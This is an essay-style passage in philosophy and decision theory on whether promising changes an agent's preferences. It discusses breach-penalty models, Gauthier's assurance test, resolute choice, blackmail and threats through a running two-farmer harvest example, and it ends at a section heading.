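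Hume found it mysterious that an act of will could create an obligation, and compared the idea to transubstantiation. He also argued against people who think that reason, not feeling, discovers moral truths. They take an obligation to be a relation between things, so a new obligation needs a new relation, but Hume held that willing changes nothing else in the universe. If they answer that the act of will is itself the new thing, then the will would have to will itself, and so on without end. Mattey doubts that a rationalist would accept the premise that starts the regress, and Cohon (2006) allows that the circle may not be vicious.

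A more modest worry is that we may not need a special power to explain the obligation. In *Do we have normative powers?* (2024), Pruss imagines promising to send you a dollar on any day your dog barks. The dog can put him under an obligation by barking, but dogs don't have normative powers. The bark only triggers a conditional duty that already existed. Promising may likewise just trigger a standing duty to do whatever we promise. Pruss tentatively favours the view that we do have normative powers, because we seem able to invent new ways of binding one another. For instance, a general might introduce a "slight command", which it would be only slightly wrong to disobey.

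This dispute matters less for the late farmer's case than for moral theory. His promise may add a fact that brings him under a standing rule, or he may be exercising a power to create the obligation outright. Neither explanation requires him to want anything new.

Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, notes the appeal of a simpler, conventionalist answer, that we can will obligations into existence by promising, and not in other ways we might imagine, because we have a social practice of promising. An example of Cohon's fits this view. Alone in your office, you can't obligate yourself to touch your ear by announcing the obligation, but you can obligate yourself to pay someone ten dollars by promising to. In *Promises and Willing to Be Obligated, with (and without) David Hume* (2016), Cohon suspects that a promise binds only if the promisor in some way chooses to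 be obligated, but she admits that she doesn't know what that choice consists in.

### Expectations and bar bills

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why promises bind without appealing to conventions or to a power to create obligations by fiat. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes in full, applies roughly when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it. A aims to give that assurance and has good reason to think he has succeeded, and all of this is out in the open between them. A must then do it, unless B consents to his not doing it or A has some special justification. Scanlon supports this with cases that *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* summarises, in which one person gets another to do something by misleading her about what he will do in return. He thinks this is wrong even if they share no convention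 or nobody has promised anything.

If the late farmer had trusted the early farmer and helped him, Principle F would explain very well why he shouldn't stay at home. It explains less well why she would trust him. Her obvious ground for expecting him to come is that he will be obliged to, but under Scanlon's principle he is obliged only if he has led her to expect him. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace objected to Scanlon's account as circular for this reason. A known straightforward maximiser can't give her any other ground for expecting him, so he never incurs the obligation.

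Scanlon discusses the related case of the profligate pal, who has broken so many promises that his friend doesn't believe the latest one. If obligations come from expectations, the pal seems free to break this promise too, which most people would find hard to accept. On Owens's view, the pal still owes his friend whatever he promised, because the friend's authority doesn't depend on believing him. How far others' expectations actually move people to keep their promises is a separate question for experiments.

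John Searle goes further than Scanlon in separating reasons from wants. According to a review of his book *Rationality in Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he opposes what he calls the Classical Model of Rationality, on which reasons for action ultimately rest on desires. He argues instead that we can create *desire-independent reasons*. The notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses* give his example of a man who orders a beer in a bar and, when the bill comes, says he has looked through his motives and can find no desire to pay. Searle replies that by ordering and drinking the beer, the man intentionally created a reason to pay, whatever he wants now.

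Few people would side with the drinker, but he has already had his beer, so this reaction may reflect fairness as much as any commitment he made by ordering. The same is true of the early farmer once his neighbour has helped him. A better test would be a promise for which the promiser received nothing. *Rational action entails rational desire* raises another objection to Searle's thesis, arguing that a viable theory would centre on rational desire instead. On such a theory, one could still criticise the drinker, but for not wanting to pay, as a rational person in his place would.

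Even if Searle is right, the farmer may have a reason to help and still not help. Searle thinks weakness of will is always possible because there is a gap between an action and its causes. A straightforward maximiser won't even be tempted to help by a reason unrelated to the future outcomes it cares about. So an obligation makes a promise credible only if the promiser is the sort of person who acts on obligations and the late farmer knows this.

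### If he kept his word, didn't he want to?

An economist may reply that someone who acts on obligations simply prefers to act on them. Sen meant his notion of commitment to block this reply. By his definition, as given in *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, a draft chapter on Sen, a person acts from commitment when he chooses an act that he believes will leave him with less personal welfare than another available act. Sen also allowed for a lucky person, such as a loving saint, whose commitments always coincide with his own good. His action still counts as committed if he would do the same thing in some circumstances where it left him worse off.

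Sen complained that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect too much of it. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his description of the ordering, which is supposed to reflect the person's interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks he should do and describe what he actually does. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

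Suppose the early farmer does turn up in the second week, out of duty and against his own interest. He prefers to help if preferring means choosing, but he would prefer to be at home if it means expecting to be better off. The draft chapter on Sen favours a third meaning, recommended by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, on which a preference ranks the options with everything taken into account. That includes his duty, so the farmer again prefers to help. Hausman also remarks that the expected-advantage meaning, which Sen called the usual one, isn't common among economists. This weakens Sen's attack on rational choice theory, but a farmer who helps out of duty still has a different reason from one who helps because he enjoys the work.

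The defender of the strong claim can reply that, whatever the farmer's reasons were, we can represent him as maximising some utility function. He chose mutual help when he could have had free help, so we give mutual help the higher utility. Before the promise he would have chosen free help, so the defender concludes that the promise changed his utility function.

Whether we describe the farmer's utility function as changing depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If "free help" is a single outcome, he ranked it above mutual help before the promise and below it afterwards, so his function changed. But we can also distinguish free help with no promise broken, at 5, from free help with a broken promise, at 1, and put mutual help between them at 3. A farmer with this ranking would stay at home if he hadn't promised and help if he had. On this description, he had the ranking all along, and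 the promise only replaced one of the outcomes open to him with a worse one. Both descriptions fit everything he did, so the fact that we can represent him as a maximiser doesn't show that he changed.

The function also doesn't show why he helped. We could write a function equally well for a farmer who fears for his reputation, one who hates breaking his word, one who thinks he owes his neighbour the day, and one who breaks every promise he makes. The reply makes the strong claim true only if preferring means choosing, and in that sense the claim was already true by definition. The late farmer can't use the reply, because she has to decide in the first week, before there is any behaviour to represent.

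### Evidence that would give the claim content

A utility function becomes informative when we can use numbers drawn from one choice to predict another. If the farmer values free help with a broken promise at 1, his breach penalty is 4. He will then help when he stands to gain only the usual 2 by staying at home. But if someone offers him a further 3 to stay at home, he should accept, since 1 + 3 is more than the 3 he gets by keeping his promise.

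We can also use the numbers to predict how he will gamble. Suppose he must decide whether to set out when he thinks there is an even chance that his neighbour has released him. Staying at home is then worth (½ × 5) + (½ × 1) = 3 to him. If setting out is also worth 3, he should be indifferent, and if he thinks his release is more likely than not, he should stay at home. A man who would stay at home only if he were certain of his release would not fit this function, even if he had kept every promise he ever made.

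Other observations would show what kind of motive he has. If the late farmer releases him and he comes anyway, he may have acquired a taste for the work. If he stays at home whenever he is sure that nobody will find out, he is protecting his reputation. Most people who keep their word would probably go home gladly if released, but would otherwise turn up even if nobody would find out that they had stayed at home.

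That pattern fits both a man who hates breaking promises and a man who thinks he owes his neighbour a day's work. Offering him a pill that abolished guilt would help show which he is. If he kept his word only to avoid feeling bad, he would have good reason to take the pill and stay at home. If he thought he owed her the day, he would see that he would still owe it after taking the pill. But someone who wanted to avoid breaking promises, rather than to avoid guilt, would refuse the pill too. In his case, explanations based on wants and on reasons predict the same conduct. They differ only on whether he dislikes breaking his word because he thinks he would be wronging her, or would dislike it anyway.

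None of this would yet show that the promise *changed* him. For that we would need to know how he regarded broken promises before he made one. If he had always been averse to breaking his word, he would be careful about giving it, and would turn down a profitable bargain if he might be unable to keep his side of it. But if he acquired the aversion only by promising, he would promise freely whenever it suited his preferences at the time, and then be surprisingly reliable afterwards.

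## How can a promise be modelled as a change in the utility function?

If promising changes what the early farmer wants, we should be able to say which outcomes he ranks differently afterwards, and by how much. Pruss's model does this with the breach penalty, p. If U is an agent's utility function before he promises to do some act A, the promise replaces U with a new function, U′:

- U′ = U for any outcome in which he does A.
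- U′ = U − p for any outcome in which he fails to do A.

The early farmer promises to help only if the late farmer helps him first. If she refuses, he has no promise to break, so the penalty affects just one of his three outcomes.

| What happens | U (before promising) | U′ (after promising) |
|---|---|---|
| She helps, and he keeps his promise | 3 | 3 |
| She helps, and he breaks his promise | 5 | 5 − p |
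| No deal | 0 | 0 |

In the second week he compares 3 with 5 − p, so any p above 2 makes his promise credible, provided she knows about it.

Economists have used much the same device. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson consider a seller who can invest 60 kronor to create 100. A buyer then proposes how to divide the 100. A selfish buyer would offer almost nothing, so a seller who foresees this won't invest. Ellingsen and Johannesson then give the buyer a personal cost, *l*, of being inconsistent. He would gain the promised amount by breaking his word, so he can credibly promise any amount up to *l*. The seller will invest only if *l* is more than 60.

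A buyer who dislikes coming out ahead needs a smaller penalty. Suppose that each krona of advantage over the seller bothers him as much as losing a quarter of a krona. Under their formula, if the seller cares only about money, a penalty of just over 30 will make the buyer keep a promise to repay the 60. The penalty needed therefore depends on what else the promiser cares about. The early farmer needs the full 2 because he doesn't care how his neighbour fares.

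### Why does keeping a promise earn no bonus?

A bonus for keeping his promise would get the farmer to the field just as reliably. If it added 3 to mutual help, going would be worth 6 to him and not going 5, so he would go. Pruss rejects bonuses because they would give us reason to promise to do things we were going to do anyway, like eating breakfast.

Smith's *A Paradox of Promising* (1997) makes a similar point about moral value. If you already plan to buy groceries on Saturday, promising your secretary that you will doesn't make buying them morally better. People warn each other against making promises they might break, but nobody recommends making a promise just because you will be able to keep it.

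The breakfast argument is less straightforward if utility only represents preferences. Suppose eating breakfast is worth 1 to you and skipping it 0. A penalty of 3 for skipping changes these numbers to 1 and −3, and a bonus of 3 for eating changes them to 4 and 0. The gap is 4 in both cases, and the zero point is arbitrary, so the two new functions describe the same preferences. Before promising, you have no reason to want either of them, since you will eat breakfast anyway.

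The bonus would tempt you to promise only if it were extra welfare, or if you valued kept promises before you made this one. In either case, we can compare promising with not promising on a single scale. So Pruss's rule against bonuses is a substantive claim about welfare, or about what people already value. It doesn't restrict a ranking you acquire when you promise.

### What if the other side can't see the penalty?

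By his original function, the early farmer wants the penalty only because it will get him help, so he needs the late farmer to notice it. Suppose that she helps a farmer who has a large enough penalty with probability r, and a farmer who has none with probability s. With the penalty he will keep his promise, so his expected utility is 3r. Without it he gets 5 whenever she trusts him by mistake, so his expected utility is 5s. Adopting the penalty pays when

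3r > 5s.

If r is 0.9 and s is 0.5, he expects 2.7 with the penalty and 2.5 without it, so he should adopt it. If s is 0.6, he expects 3 without it, so he does better to stay as he is and hope that she misjudges him. She still trusts honest men much more often than dishonest ones in this second case, but a dishonest man gains more each time she trusts him, so she would have to judge more accurately for him to be better off adopting the penalty.

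Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person would want a utility function with a conscience. His example of a visible sign of conscience is blushing. A blush can be embarrassing when it reveals a lie, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage in situations that require trust.

The economist David Friedman applies this idea to employees who might steal. An employer loses what they take and also pays to watch them, so dishonesty usually costs the employer more than the employee gains. If employers could read each worker's utility function on his forehead, they would pay honest workers a premium larger than the proceeds of theft. In *The Rational Bully*, Friedman says our utility functions are written there "with a somewhat blurry crayon", meaning that our voices, faces and movements partly reveal them.

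The signs of a penalty also have to be clear enough for the late farmer to gain by acting on them. Suppose she helps at the rates in the first example, 0.9 and 0.5, and that a fraction q of the farmers who make promises to her have the penalty. Her expected utility is then 3 × 0.9q − 2 × 0.5(1 − q), or 3.7q − 1. If fewer than about 27% of them have it, she would do better to help nobody. So r and s depend on how common the penalty is, as well as on how well she can detect it. Where few people keep their word, a farmer who acquires a penalty may get no help, because the late farmer no longer acts on what she sees in anyone's face.

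### Blackmail, and a power that only works downwards

Pruss developed his model while thinking about blackmail. John, who is very good at predicting what Patrick will do, is considering blackmailing him. Once John has made his demand, Patrick loses less by paying than by refusing, so he will pay. John foresees this and makes the demand. Patrick would have been better off as the sort of person who refuses, because John wouldn't have taken the risk.

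*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a paper on how artificial agents should make decisions, describes a similar case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy trading program at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He would also lose $150 million if the virus went off, so he releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay. If the program judges each action by what it will cause, it pays once the virus is out.

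Suppose Patrick's payoffs, in millions, are 0 if John leaves him alone, −100 if he pays and −150 if he refuses. If he promises never to pay a blackmailer, paying is worth −100 − p. When p is more than 50, he would rather refuse, and John foresees this and leaves him alone. Patrick's commitment is a *threat*, a conditional commitment that would leave him worse off if he had to carry it out. If John misjudges him, Patrick loses 150 instead of 100. The early farmer doesn't take this risk, because he is better off than with no deal even when he has to keep his promise.

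A mere policy of refusing might not be enough. Pruss points out that Patrick would gain by dropping the policy once John made his demand, and that John could foresee this. The early farmer faces the same *reversion problem*, because once his commitment has got him his neighbour's help, he seems to have reason to drop it. Pruss's solution is to let the agent lower the utility of any outcome as much as he likes, but never raise it.

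Suppose the early farmer took on a penalty of 3. In the second week, helping is worth 3 to him and staying at home is worth 2. He could make himself stay at home by lowering the value of helping to 1, but then he would get 2 instead of the 3 he can get by helping. To gain by staying at home, he would need to raise its value above 3, which he can't do.

The same holds for any penalty and any number of options. If an agent can only lower his utilities, no option can end up worth more to him than it is now, so his best option after the change can't be worth more than his best option before it. He may be able to change which option he will choose, but he can't gain by doing so.

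### Is the restriction needed?

If utility means welfare, Pruss's agent does need the restriction. With the penalty in place, the farmer is better off helping, at 3, than staying at home, at 2. But if he could cancel the penalty, he could stay at home and get 5, so he would cancel it as soon as she had finished helping him. If she knew that he could cancel it, she wouldn't help him.

If utility means the farmer's current ranking, he has no such motive. He now ranks helping above staying at home with a broken promise. If he cancelled the penalty, he would stay at home, which is the worse outcome by his current ranking. He would then give staying at home a 5, but he has no present interest in becoming someone who does. The restriction may therefore be unnecessary, since it forbids something he doesn't want to do. It would still matter if he had another reason to cancel the penalty, for instance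 if someone paid him to do it.

The restriction also wouldn't stop him from restoring his old preferences if he did want to. A farmer who can only lower utilities can leave free help at 2 and lower the other two outcomes by 3, so that mutual help is worth 0 and no deal −3. Each outcome is then 3 below its original value, and since the zero point is arbitrary, he has his old preferences back. If the numbers measure welfare, doing this leaves him with 2 when he could have had 3, so he won't attempt it. If they only represent his ranking, raising one outcome is equivalent to lowering all the others. In that case, the late farmer is protected because the promiser now prefers to keep his word.

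On either reading, the penalty has to be in place before the other side makes its prediction. In what Soares and Fallenstein call the retro blackmail problem, the researcher obtains a copy of the program's original code before the program can modify itself. Later changes to the program can't affect that copy. If the program considers only the effects of its actions, then by its own calculation, binding itself to refuse has no benefit and could lose it an extra $50 million. It therefore leaves itself unchanged, and the researcher, who can work this out from the old copy, demands the money.

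Pruss equates the retro-blackmail story with the worry about dropping a policy. But the program in this story never adopts the policy, so being unable to raise its utilities doesn't help it. The early farmer is better off, because the late farmer forms her opinion of him after he has promised.

### How large should the penalty be?

Any penalty above 2 gets the early farmer his help, but a very large one is risky because circumstances can change before he is due to keep his promise. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a storm will damage his barn in the second week, and that a day away from home would then lower his utility by 20 instead of 2. If the storm came, helping her would leave him with 5 − 20 = −15.

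With a penalty of 3, he helps in an ordinary week and stays at home after a storm. His expected utility by his original function is (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 5) = 3.2. With a penalty of 30, he would help in both cases, and his expected utility by that function would be only (0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 15) = 1.2. The late farmer would prefer him to have the larger penalty, but even with the smaller one she can expect (0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 2) = 2.5 from helping him, which is much better than no deal.

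Someone whose penalty for breaking a promise is always large can still protect himself by promising less. Koch and Lange (2026) found in *Making and breaking promises* that people who were uncertain what it would cost them to contribute to a public good made rather conservative pledges, at least when there was no process for reviewing the pledges. We would expect this if people know that breaking a pledge will bother them.

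Large penalties can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2020) model two partners who each promise a level of effort between 0 and 1 and then choose how hard to work. Each partner gets the product of the two efforts, minus a cost that rises with the square of his own effort. He also suffers a penalty that rises with the square of the gap between his promised and actual effort.

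At one of the levels considered for the disutility of effort, a partner who faces no penalty does best by working about 91% as hard as the other. Each therefore undercuts the other until neither does anything, although both would gain if both worked hard. Very large penalties lead to the same result, because the partners then have to do almost exactly what they promised, so each undercuts the other's promise and neither promises anything. With intermediate penalties, a promise is believable, but the partner who hears it can still respond by working harder. If the disutility of effort is low enough, both then promise as much as they can.

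Heller and Sturrock also suppose that the penalties which earn people more become more common over time. When effort takes little out of people, the only stable population in which everyone has the same penalty is one with an intermediate penalty. But they assume that partners can see each other's penalties perfectly, and Friedman's crayon suggests that real partners can't. Their result also doesn't carry over directly to the harvest, where the late farmer has finished her work before the early farmer begins his, and his only choice is whether to help.

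Pruss's agent can make the penalty any size he likes, but people who make promises seem to have less freedom to set how strongly they are bound. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind observe that a promise to look after someone's horse while she is on holiday binds more strongly than a promise to look after her thyme. Swearing an oath about the thyme may strengthen the obligation a little, but you can't make it very strong just by declaring that it is.

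They explain this by arguing that every valid promise has a *point*, a reason to do the thing for the promisee's sake that the promiser communicates in making the promise. The promise strengthens this reason and shields it from some competing ones. They think it multiplies the reason's strength rather than adding a fixed amount. A fixed addition would have to be tiny, because a promise to pass on someone's regards hardly binds at all, and so it couldn't explain why a promise to care for an imprisoned friend's daughter makes such a difference.

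On this account, the early farmer's obligation depends on how much his neighbour needs him, and would lapse if hail destroyed her crop. A realistic penalty p would behave the same way. But Riedener and Schwind describe the strength of his obligation, and a man who doesn't care about his obligations could owe her a great deal and still have a penalty of zero.

### Who can cancel it?

The late farmer can remove the penalty by releasing him from his promise. Pruss's restriction applies only to the agent's power over himself, so it allows someone else to raise the utility of staying at home back to 5. This makes promises more flexible than a penalty that nobody can lift. If he would rather pay her than spend a day in her field, and she would rather have the money, she can release him and both will be better off.

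It also matters whom one promises, because that person can release one from the promise. If Patrick promises John never to pay him, the promise is worthless, because John will gladly release him from it. Patrick needs to make the promise to somebody who wants blackmailers to fail.

Smith notes that this safeguard can fail if the promisee is unconscious or does not realise that the promised act will harm her. More importantly, she may not mind if the act harms other people.

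### Promising to do the worse thing

Smith's main example is a dean, Baker, who has money for one teaching post. If she gives the post to the Classics department, it will hold a fair search and hire her cousin, the best candidate. Other departments need the post more, so she ought to give it to one of them. Instead she promises it to Classics and keeps her promise. The head of Classics has no reason to release her.

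Lin, in *Promising to Do Wrong*, gives a version with numbers that represent the strength of the moral reasons for each option, not anyone's preferences. Giving the post to Classics is worth 8 and giving it to History is worth 10. Suppose that keeping a promise adds 5 and breaking one subtracts 5.

| | Post goes to Classics | Post goes to History |
|---|---|---|
| Baker makes no promise | 8 | 10 |
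| She promises Classics, with a bonus and a penalty | 8 + 5 = 13 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| She promises Classics, with a penalty only | 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

With the bonus, Baker's best course is to promise the post to Classics and give it to them, which scores 13. Morality would then require her to favour her cousin, not just allow it. Smith solves this by dropping the bonus. The best course is then to make no promise and give the post to History, which scores 10. This works whatever the numbers are, because a promise that can only subtract value can't make any course of action better than it would have been without the promise. Pruss's farmer can't escape by lowering his utilities for the same reason.

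But some promises to do the worse thing are worth making. In another of Smith's examples, a dean promises three posts to Chemistry, although other departments need them more, because an outstanding candidate will agree to run Chemistry only if she gets them. This promise brings the university a benefit that outweighs the misallocated posts, whereas Baker's promise to Classics gains it nothing. The harvest is similar to the Chemistry case. A day in his neighbour's field is in itself worse for the early farmer than a day at home, but he promises it because the promise gets his corn harvested.

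Once Baker has made her promise, she should keep it even under the penalty-only version, since 8 is more than 5. Smith thinks this may be correct. If you wrongly injure someone, you acquire a duty to compensate him, and a wrongful promise may create a duty in the same way. She also considers whether such a promise may bind only to the extent that people have come to rely on it. Lin points out that a weaker promise needn't have this result. If keeping and breaking count for only 0.5 each, History still scores higher, at 9.5 to 8.5.

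Riedener and Schwind would let some of these penalties fall to zero. If Uma promises Theo that she will kill his rival for a job, she has no obligation to kill anyone, though she may owe him some legitimate help, such as proofreading his application. They think a promise creates no obligation at all if its whole point is to get someone out of a duty. This seems right, and it is a problem for the simple model. Pruss's agent can attach a penalty to anything, so a large enough one would make him keep a promise to commit murder. To rule this out, we would have to restrict which outcomes a promise can make worse in the agent's utility function.

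Lin rejects Smith's view that breaking a promise has disvalue in itself but keeping one has no value in itself. Smith supports it with the case of two graduates who each give $25 to their old university, only one of whom had pledged the money. She assumes that nobody relied on the pledge, so the pledged gift seems no better than the other. Lin replies with the case of Sandra, who promises her secretary that she will go shopping on Saturday but innocently mixes up the days and goes on Sunday. This hardly affects the secretary, and breaking the promise doesn't seem to make what Sandra did any worse. So if the graduates' case shows that keeping a promise has no value in itself, Sandra's case seems to show that breaking one has no disvalue in itself.

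Sandra's case is less decisive than it looks, because we may be excusing an honest mistake. If she had remembered the day and gone on Sunday because she felt like it, the secretary would have had a small complaint. The objection also targets a claim about moral value. Someone who says that promising changed Sandra's preferences only has to show that she would now rather not break her word, whether or not breaking it makes the world worse.

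On Lin's own proposal, a promise makes it harder to justify omitting the promised act, but doesn't make the alternatives any worse. Lin distinguishes how far a reason can *justify* an act from how far it can *require* one. After the promise, giving the post to Classics has a justifying strength of 8 and a requiring strength of 8 + 5 = 13, while giving it to History has a strength of 10 for both. An option is permissible only if its justifying strength is at least as great as the other's requiring strength. Classics falls short by 2 and History by 3, so Baker's promise leaves her with no permissible option.

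Lin tentatively suggests that she should then take the one that fails by less. Under that rule, she should keep a promise only if it adds more than 4, whereas in Smith's penalty-only version anything above 2 is enough. If Lin is right, subtracting one number from a utility function can't represent every way a promise changes our reasons, though it might still predict what a promiser will do.

### A new value or a self-imposed fine?

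Pruss thinks we can picture his model as a promise or as self-punishment. Patrick could promise not to pay blackmailers, or he could build a robot that gives him a painful shock if he ever pays one. Both lower the utility of paying, but the robot is a commitment device that, like the liquid on the piano keys, leaves his preferences as they were.

Heath White, commenting on Pruss's post, suggested that guilt and other people's disapproval already do this for most of us, and that they are stronger than the satisfaction and praise we get for keeping our word. Pruss's breakfast argument gives us a reason to welcome this imbalance, which some people regret. If keeping a promise felt as good as breaking one feels bad, we might waste a lot of time making pointless promises. On White's account, too, a promise adds a penalty for breaking it without changing the promiser's values.

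A fine of 3 and a change of values worth 3 have the same effect on the early farmer's choice in the second week. We could tell them apart by offering to remove the penalty, as with the pill that abolished guilt. A farmer who expects a shock would give up anything worth less than 2 to have the robot switched off, while one who now cares about keeping his word would give up nothing.

The two also differ in what the farmer loses when he has to break his promise. If he has built the robot, then after the storm he stays at home to mend his barn and also gets a shock, so he should want the smallest penalty that will work, just above 2. If the promise has changed only how he ranks the outcomes, then by his original function he loses nothing when he breaks it, and any penalty between 2 and 20 would serve him equally well.

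The farmer whose corn ripens later could reasonably prefer either the robot or a change in the other farmer's values. She can inspect a robot, but its owner will have a motive to sabotage it as soon as she has brought in his corn. If his values have changed, he has no such motive, but she has to judge from his face and voice whether they have.

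## Can an agent keep its word by changing how it decides instead of what it wants?

The early farmer may be able to keep his word without a robot or new values. Gauthier thinks the farmer can still rank free help at 5, mutual help at 3 and no deal at 0, and turn up in the second week, provided he stops choosing each act by its consequences. This would still be self-modification, but it would change how he chooses, given his ranking, and not his utility function. Gauthier developed two versions of this idea, ten years apart, which differ on threats.

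### If it paid to intend it, do it

Gauthier presented the first version of this idea in a 1984 article on deterrence and in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) sums it up in two rules: an intention is rational if forming it maximises expected utility, and an act is rational if intending it maximised expected utility.

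In the first week, the early farmer can expect 3 if he intends to return his neighbour's help and 0 if he doesn't, so he should intend to return it. In the second week, he asks whether forming that intention benefited him, rather than comparing 3 with 5. He sees that it did, so he helps her.

He would do better still if he could seem trustworthy while planning to stay at home. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit reports that Gauthier thought people too "translucent" for this, since we can't always hide our intentions while making a deal. Friedman's blurry crayon rests on the same assumption. As with the breach penalty, the new way of deciding benefits the farmer only if his neighbour is good enough at telling him apart from one who decides in the old way.

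The first theory also supports some threats. In an example of Gauthier's, a woman whose farm is near the public road shares the upkeep of a lane with a man whose farm lies beyond hers. He announces that he will stop contributing, because she needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. She could threaten to let it go to ruin if he stops. Suppose shared upkeep is worth 3 to her, doing all the work herself 1, and a ruined lane 0. If her threat has an 80% chance of working, its expected utility is (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 0) = 2.4, whereas saying nothing gets her 1. Under this theory, she should therefore make the threat. If he stops contributing anyway, she should carry it out and get 0, even though she could still get 1 by maintaining the lane herself.

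### Better off than if you had never promised

By 1994 Gauthier had come to think that someone whose threat has failed shouldn't carry it out. When she made the threat, she believed it was her best course, and she would have to ignore the evidence of its failure to go ahead. A farmer whose crop ripens first, and who gets his neighbour's help by assuring him that he will help in return, has no such evidence against his assurance. Once the neighbour has brought in the early crop, the assurance has done what the farmer hoped it would.

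Gauthier therefore changed the test. Johanna Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), boils it down to two questions that an agent should ask when the time comes to act on an assurance:

1. How well would I have done if I had never given any assurance?
2. How well will I do if I act on this one?

If acting on an assurance would leave an agent worse off than never having given it, he is free to do whatever is best from now on. Otherwise he should keep his word. The early farmer would have had 0 without his assurance and will have 3 if he honours it, so he helps. The 5 he could get by staying at home is not part of the comparison.

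Gauthier arrived at this test by trying simpler ones. He starts from the idea that some acts rule out certain later intentions. You can buy a plane ticket to Boston without intending to use it, but you can't sincerely assure someone of your help while intending to withhold it. So a first proposal is that you should never do anything you couldn't have intended when you gave your word.

That proposal is too strict. Suppose you sincerely promise to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an interview that matters a great deal to your future. The meeting isn't important, and missing it would be a minor inconvenience to the other person. Gauthier thinks it is clearly rational to break this promise, and on his final test it is, because keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had said nothing. (He is discussing rationality here and leaves morality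 aside.)

The second proposal, that only sensible assurances bind, lets people off too easily. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth $120 to you, when you should have known that the seller would take $50. She hands it over, and she can neither make you pay nor damage your reputation. Your offer wasn't sensible, so the second proposal would let you keep the money. But she would be foolish to deal with you at all if she knew that you would pay only when you still thought your offer was the best you could have made. The final test requires you to pay, because paying still leaves you $20 better off than with no deal, even though you could have been $70 better off.

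The test therefore requires people to keep poor bargains but not losing ones. It also explains why threats fail. If the woman on the lane carries out her threat, she ends with 0, whereas she would have had 1 if she had never made it. She can work this out in advance, so she can't sincerely make the threat.

Gauthier adds that an agent who means to give sincere assurances can't even keep considering the alternative. If the early farmer plans to help or stay at home depending on which looks better in the second week, he already has a conditional intention to stay at home, and that is enough to make his assurance insincere.

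### Promises that might turn out badly

The new test has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with a riskier harvest. You ask a neighbour for help and offer yours in return. Without a deal, you get 5 and your neighbour gets 9. If you help each other, your neighbour gets 10, and you have an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. You will know which you got before your turn to help.

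Promising looks worthwhile because its expected payoff is (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0) = 6.4, compared with 5 for not promising. But if you are unlucky, keeping your word leaves you with 0 instead of the 5 you could have had without promising, so under the test you may break your promise. Your neighbour gets nothing for helping you if you don't help back, so their expected payoff from helping is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than the 9 they get from not helping. You therefore get no help, although an unconditional promise would have been better for both of you on average.

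How much this matters depends on how much risk of a broken promise the other side can accept. In the earlier storm example, helping after the barn was damaged would have left the early farmer with −15. The test lets him stay at home in that case, just as a breach penalty of 3 did, and his neighbour still expects 2.5 from dealing with him. In Gauthier's riskier case, the neighbour has so little to gain that even a one-in-five chance of a broken promise makes the deal not worth taking.

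Gauthier's remedy is to let people commit themselves to policies as well as to single acts. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may lose it money on a particular occasion, but it should still retaliate if, even after that loss, it is better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The same goes for a policy of giving risky assurances. The remedy even makes some threats rational to carry out again. For example, if the woman on the lane once gained 2 by winning a similar dispute with a threat, she would lose only 1 by carrying out a failed threat now.

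He rejects what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the agent more if they failed than the whole policy could ever gain. He also suspects that all threats might be irrational among fully rational people, because the rational response to a threat may be a policy of not giving in.

This makes the theory more flexible but vaguer. To say whether the woman should let the lane go to ruin, we now have to decide whether her threat belongs to a policy and how many past successes to count as part of it. This problem doesn't arise with a single assurance about one harvest.

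### Sticking to the plan

McClennen recommends *resolute choice*, which is close to Gauthier's method. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and follows it, even at points where he would choose differently if he were deciding afresh. A myopic agent takes each choice as it comes, while a sophisticated agent predicts his later choices and avoids starting anything he won't finish. The straightforward maximiser in the harvest story is sophisticated, so he foresees that he will stay at home and gives up hope of a deal. A resolute farmer plans to get help and return it, and does so.

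Thoma uses an everyday example to compare these agents. You would like to watch one episode of a television series in your coffee break and then go back to work, but you would rather watch none than two. Once you have seen the first, though, you will prefer two to one, and one to none. If you are sophisticated, you foresee that you would watch two, so you watch none, even though you always prefer one to none. If you are resolute, you watch one and stop.

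According to Adrian Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks the later self has its own incentive to follow the earlier self's plan, so he doesn't ask it to obey blindly. Piper explains that a person must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. Part of her defence is that planning saves resources she values at both times. The early farmer can defend his plan in a similar way, because he prefers 3 to 0 in both weeks.

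Thoma argues that this kind of defence fails for the television viewer. After the first episode, the viewer's preferences have changed, and the best strategy by her new ranking would have been one that let her watch two. No single strategy is therefore best by her preferences throughout. But Thoma points out that the farmers' preferences never change. If it is ever rational to stick to a plan because it was best, it should be rational in the harvest case, where the farmers still have the ranking that made the plan best.

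The farmer may still be letting the "dead hand of the past" guide him. In the second week he prefers the plan to no deal, but he prefers staying at home to both. McClennen later based his account on coordination games, in which people commit themselves to rules that make cooperation possible, according to a review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier. Such rules suit Alice and Bob in their separate booths better than the early farmer, who gains by breaking his rule.

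### Has a resolute farmer changed what he wants?

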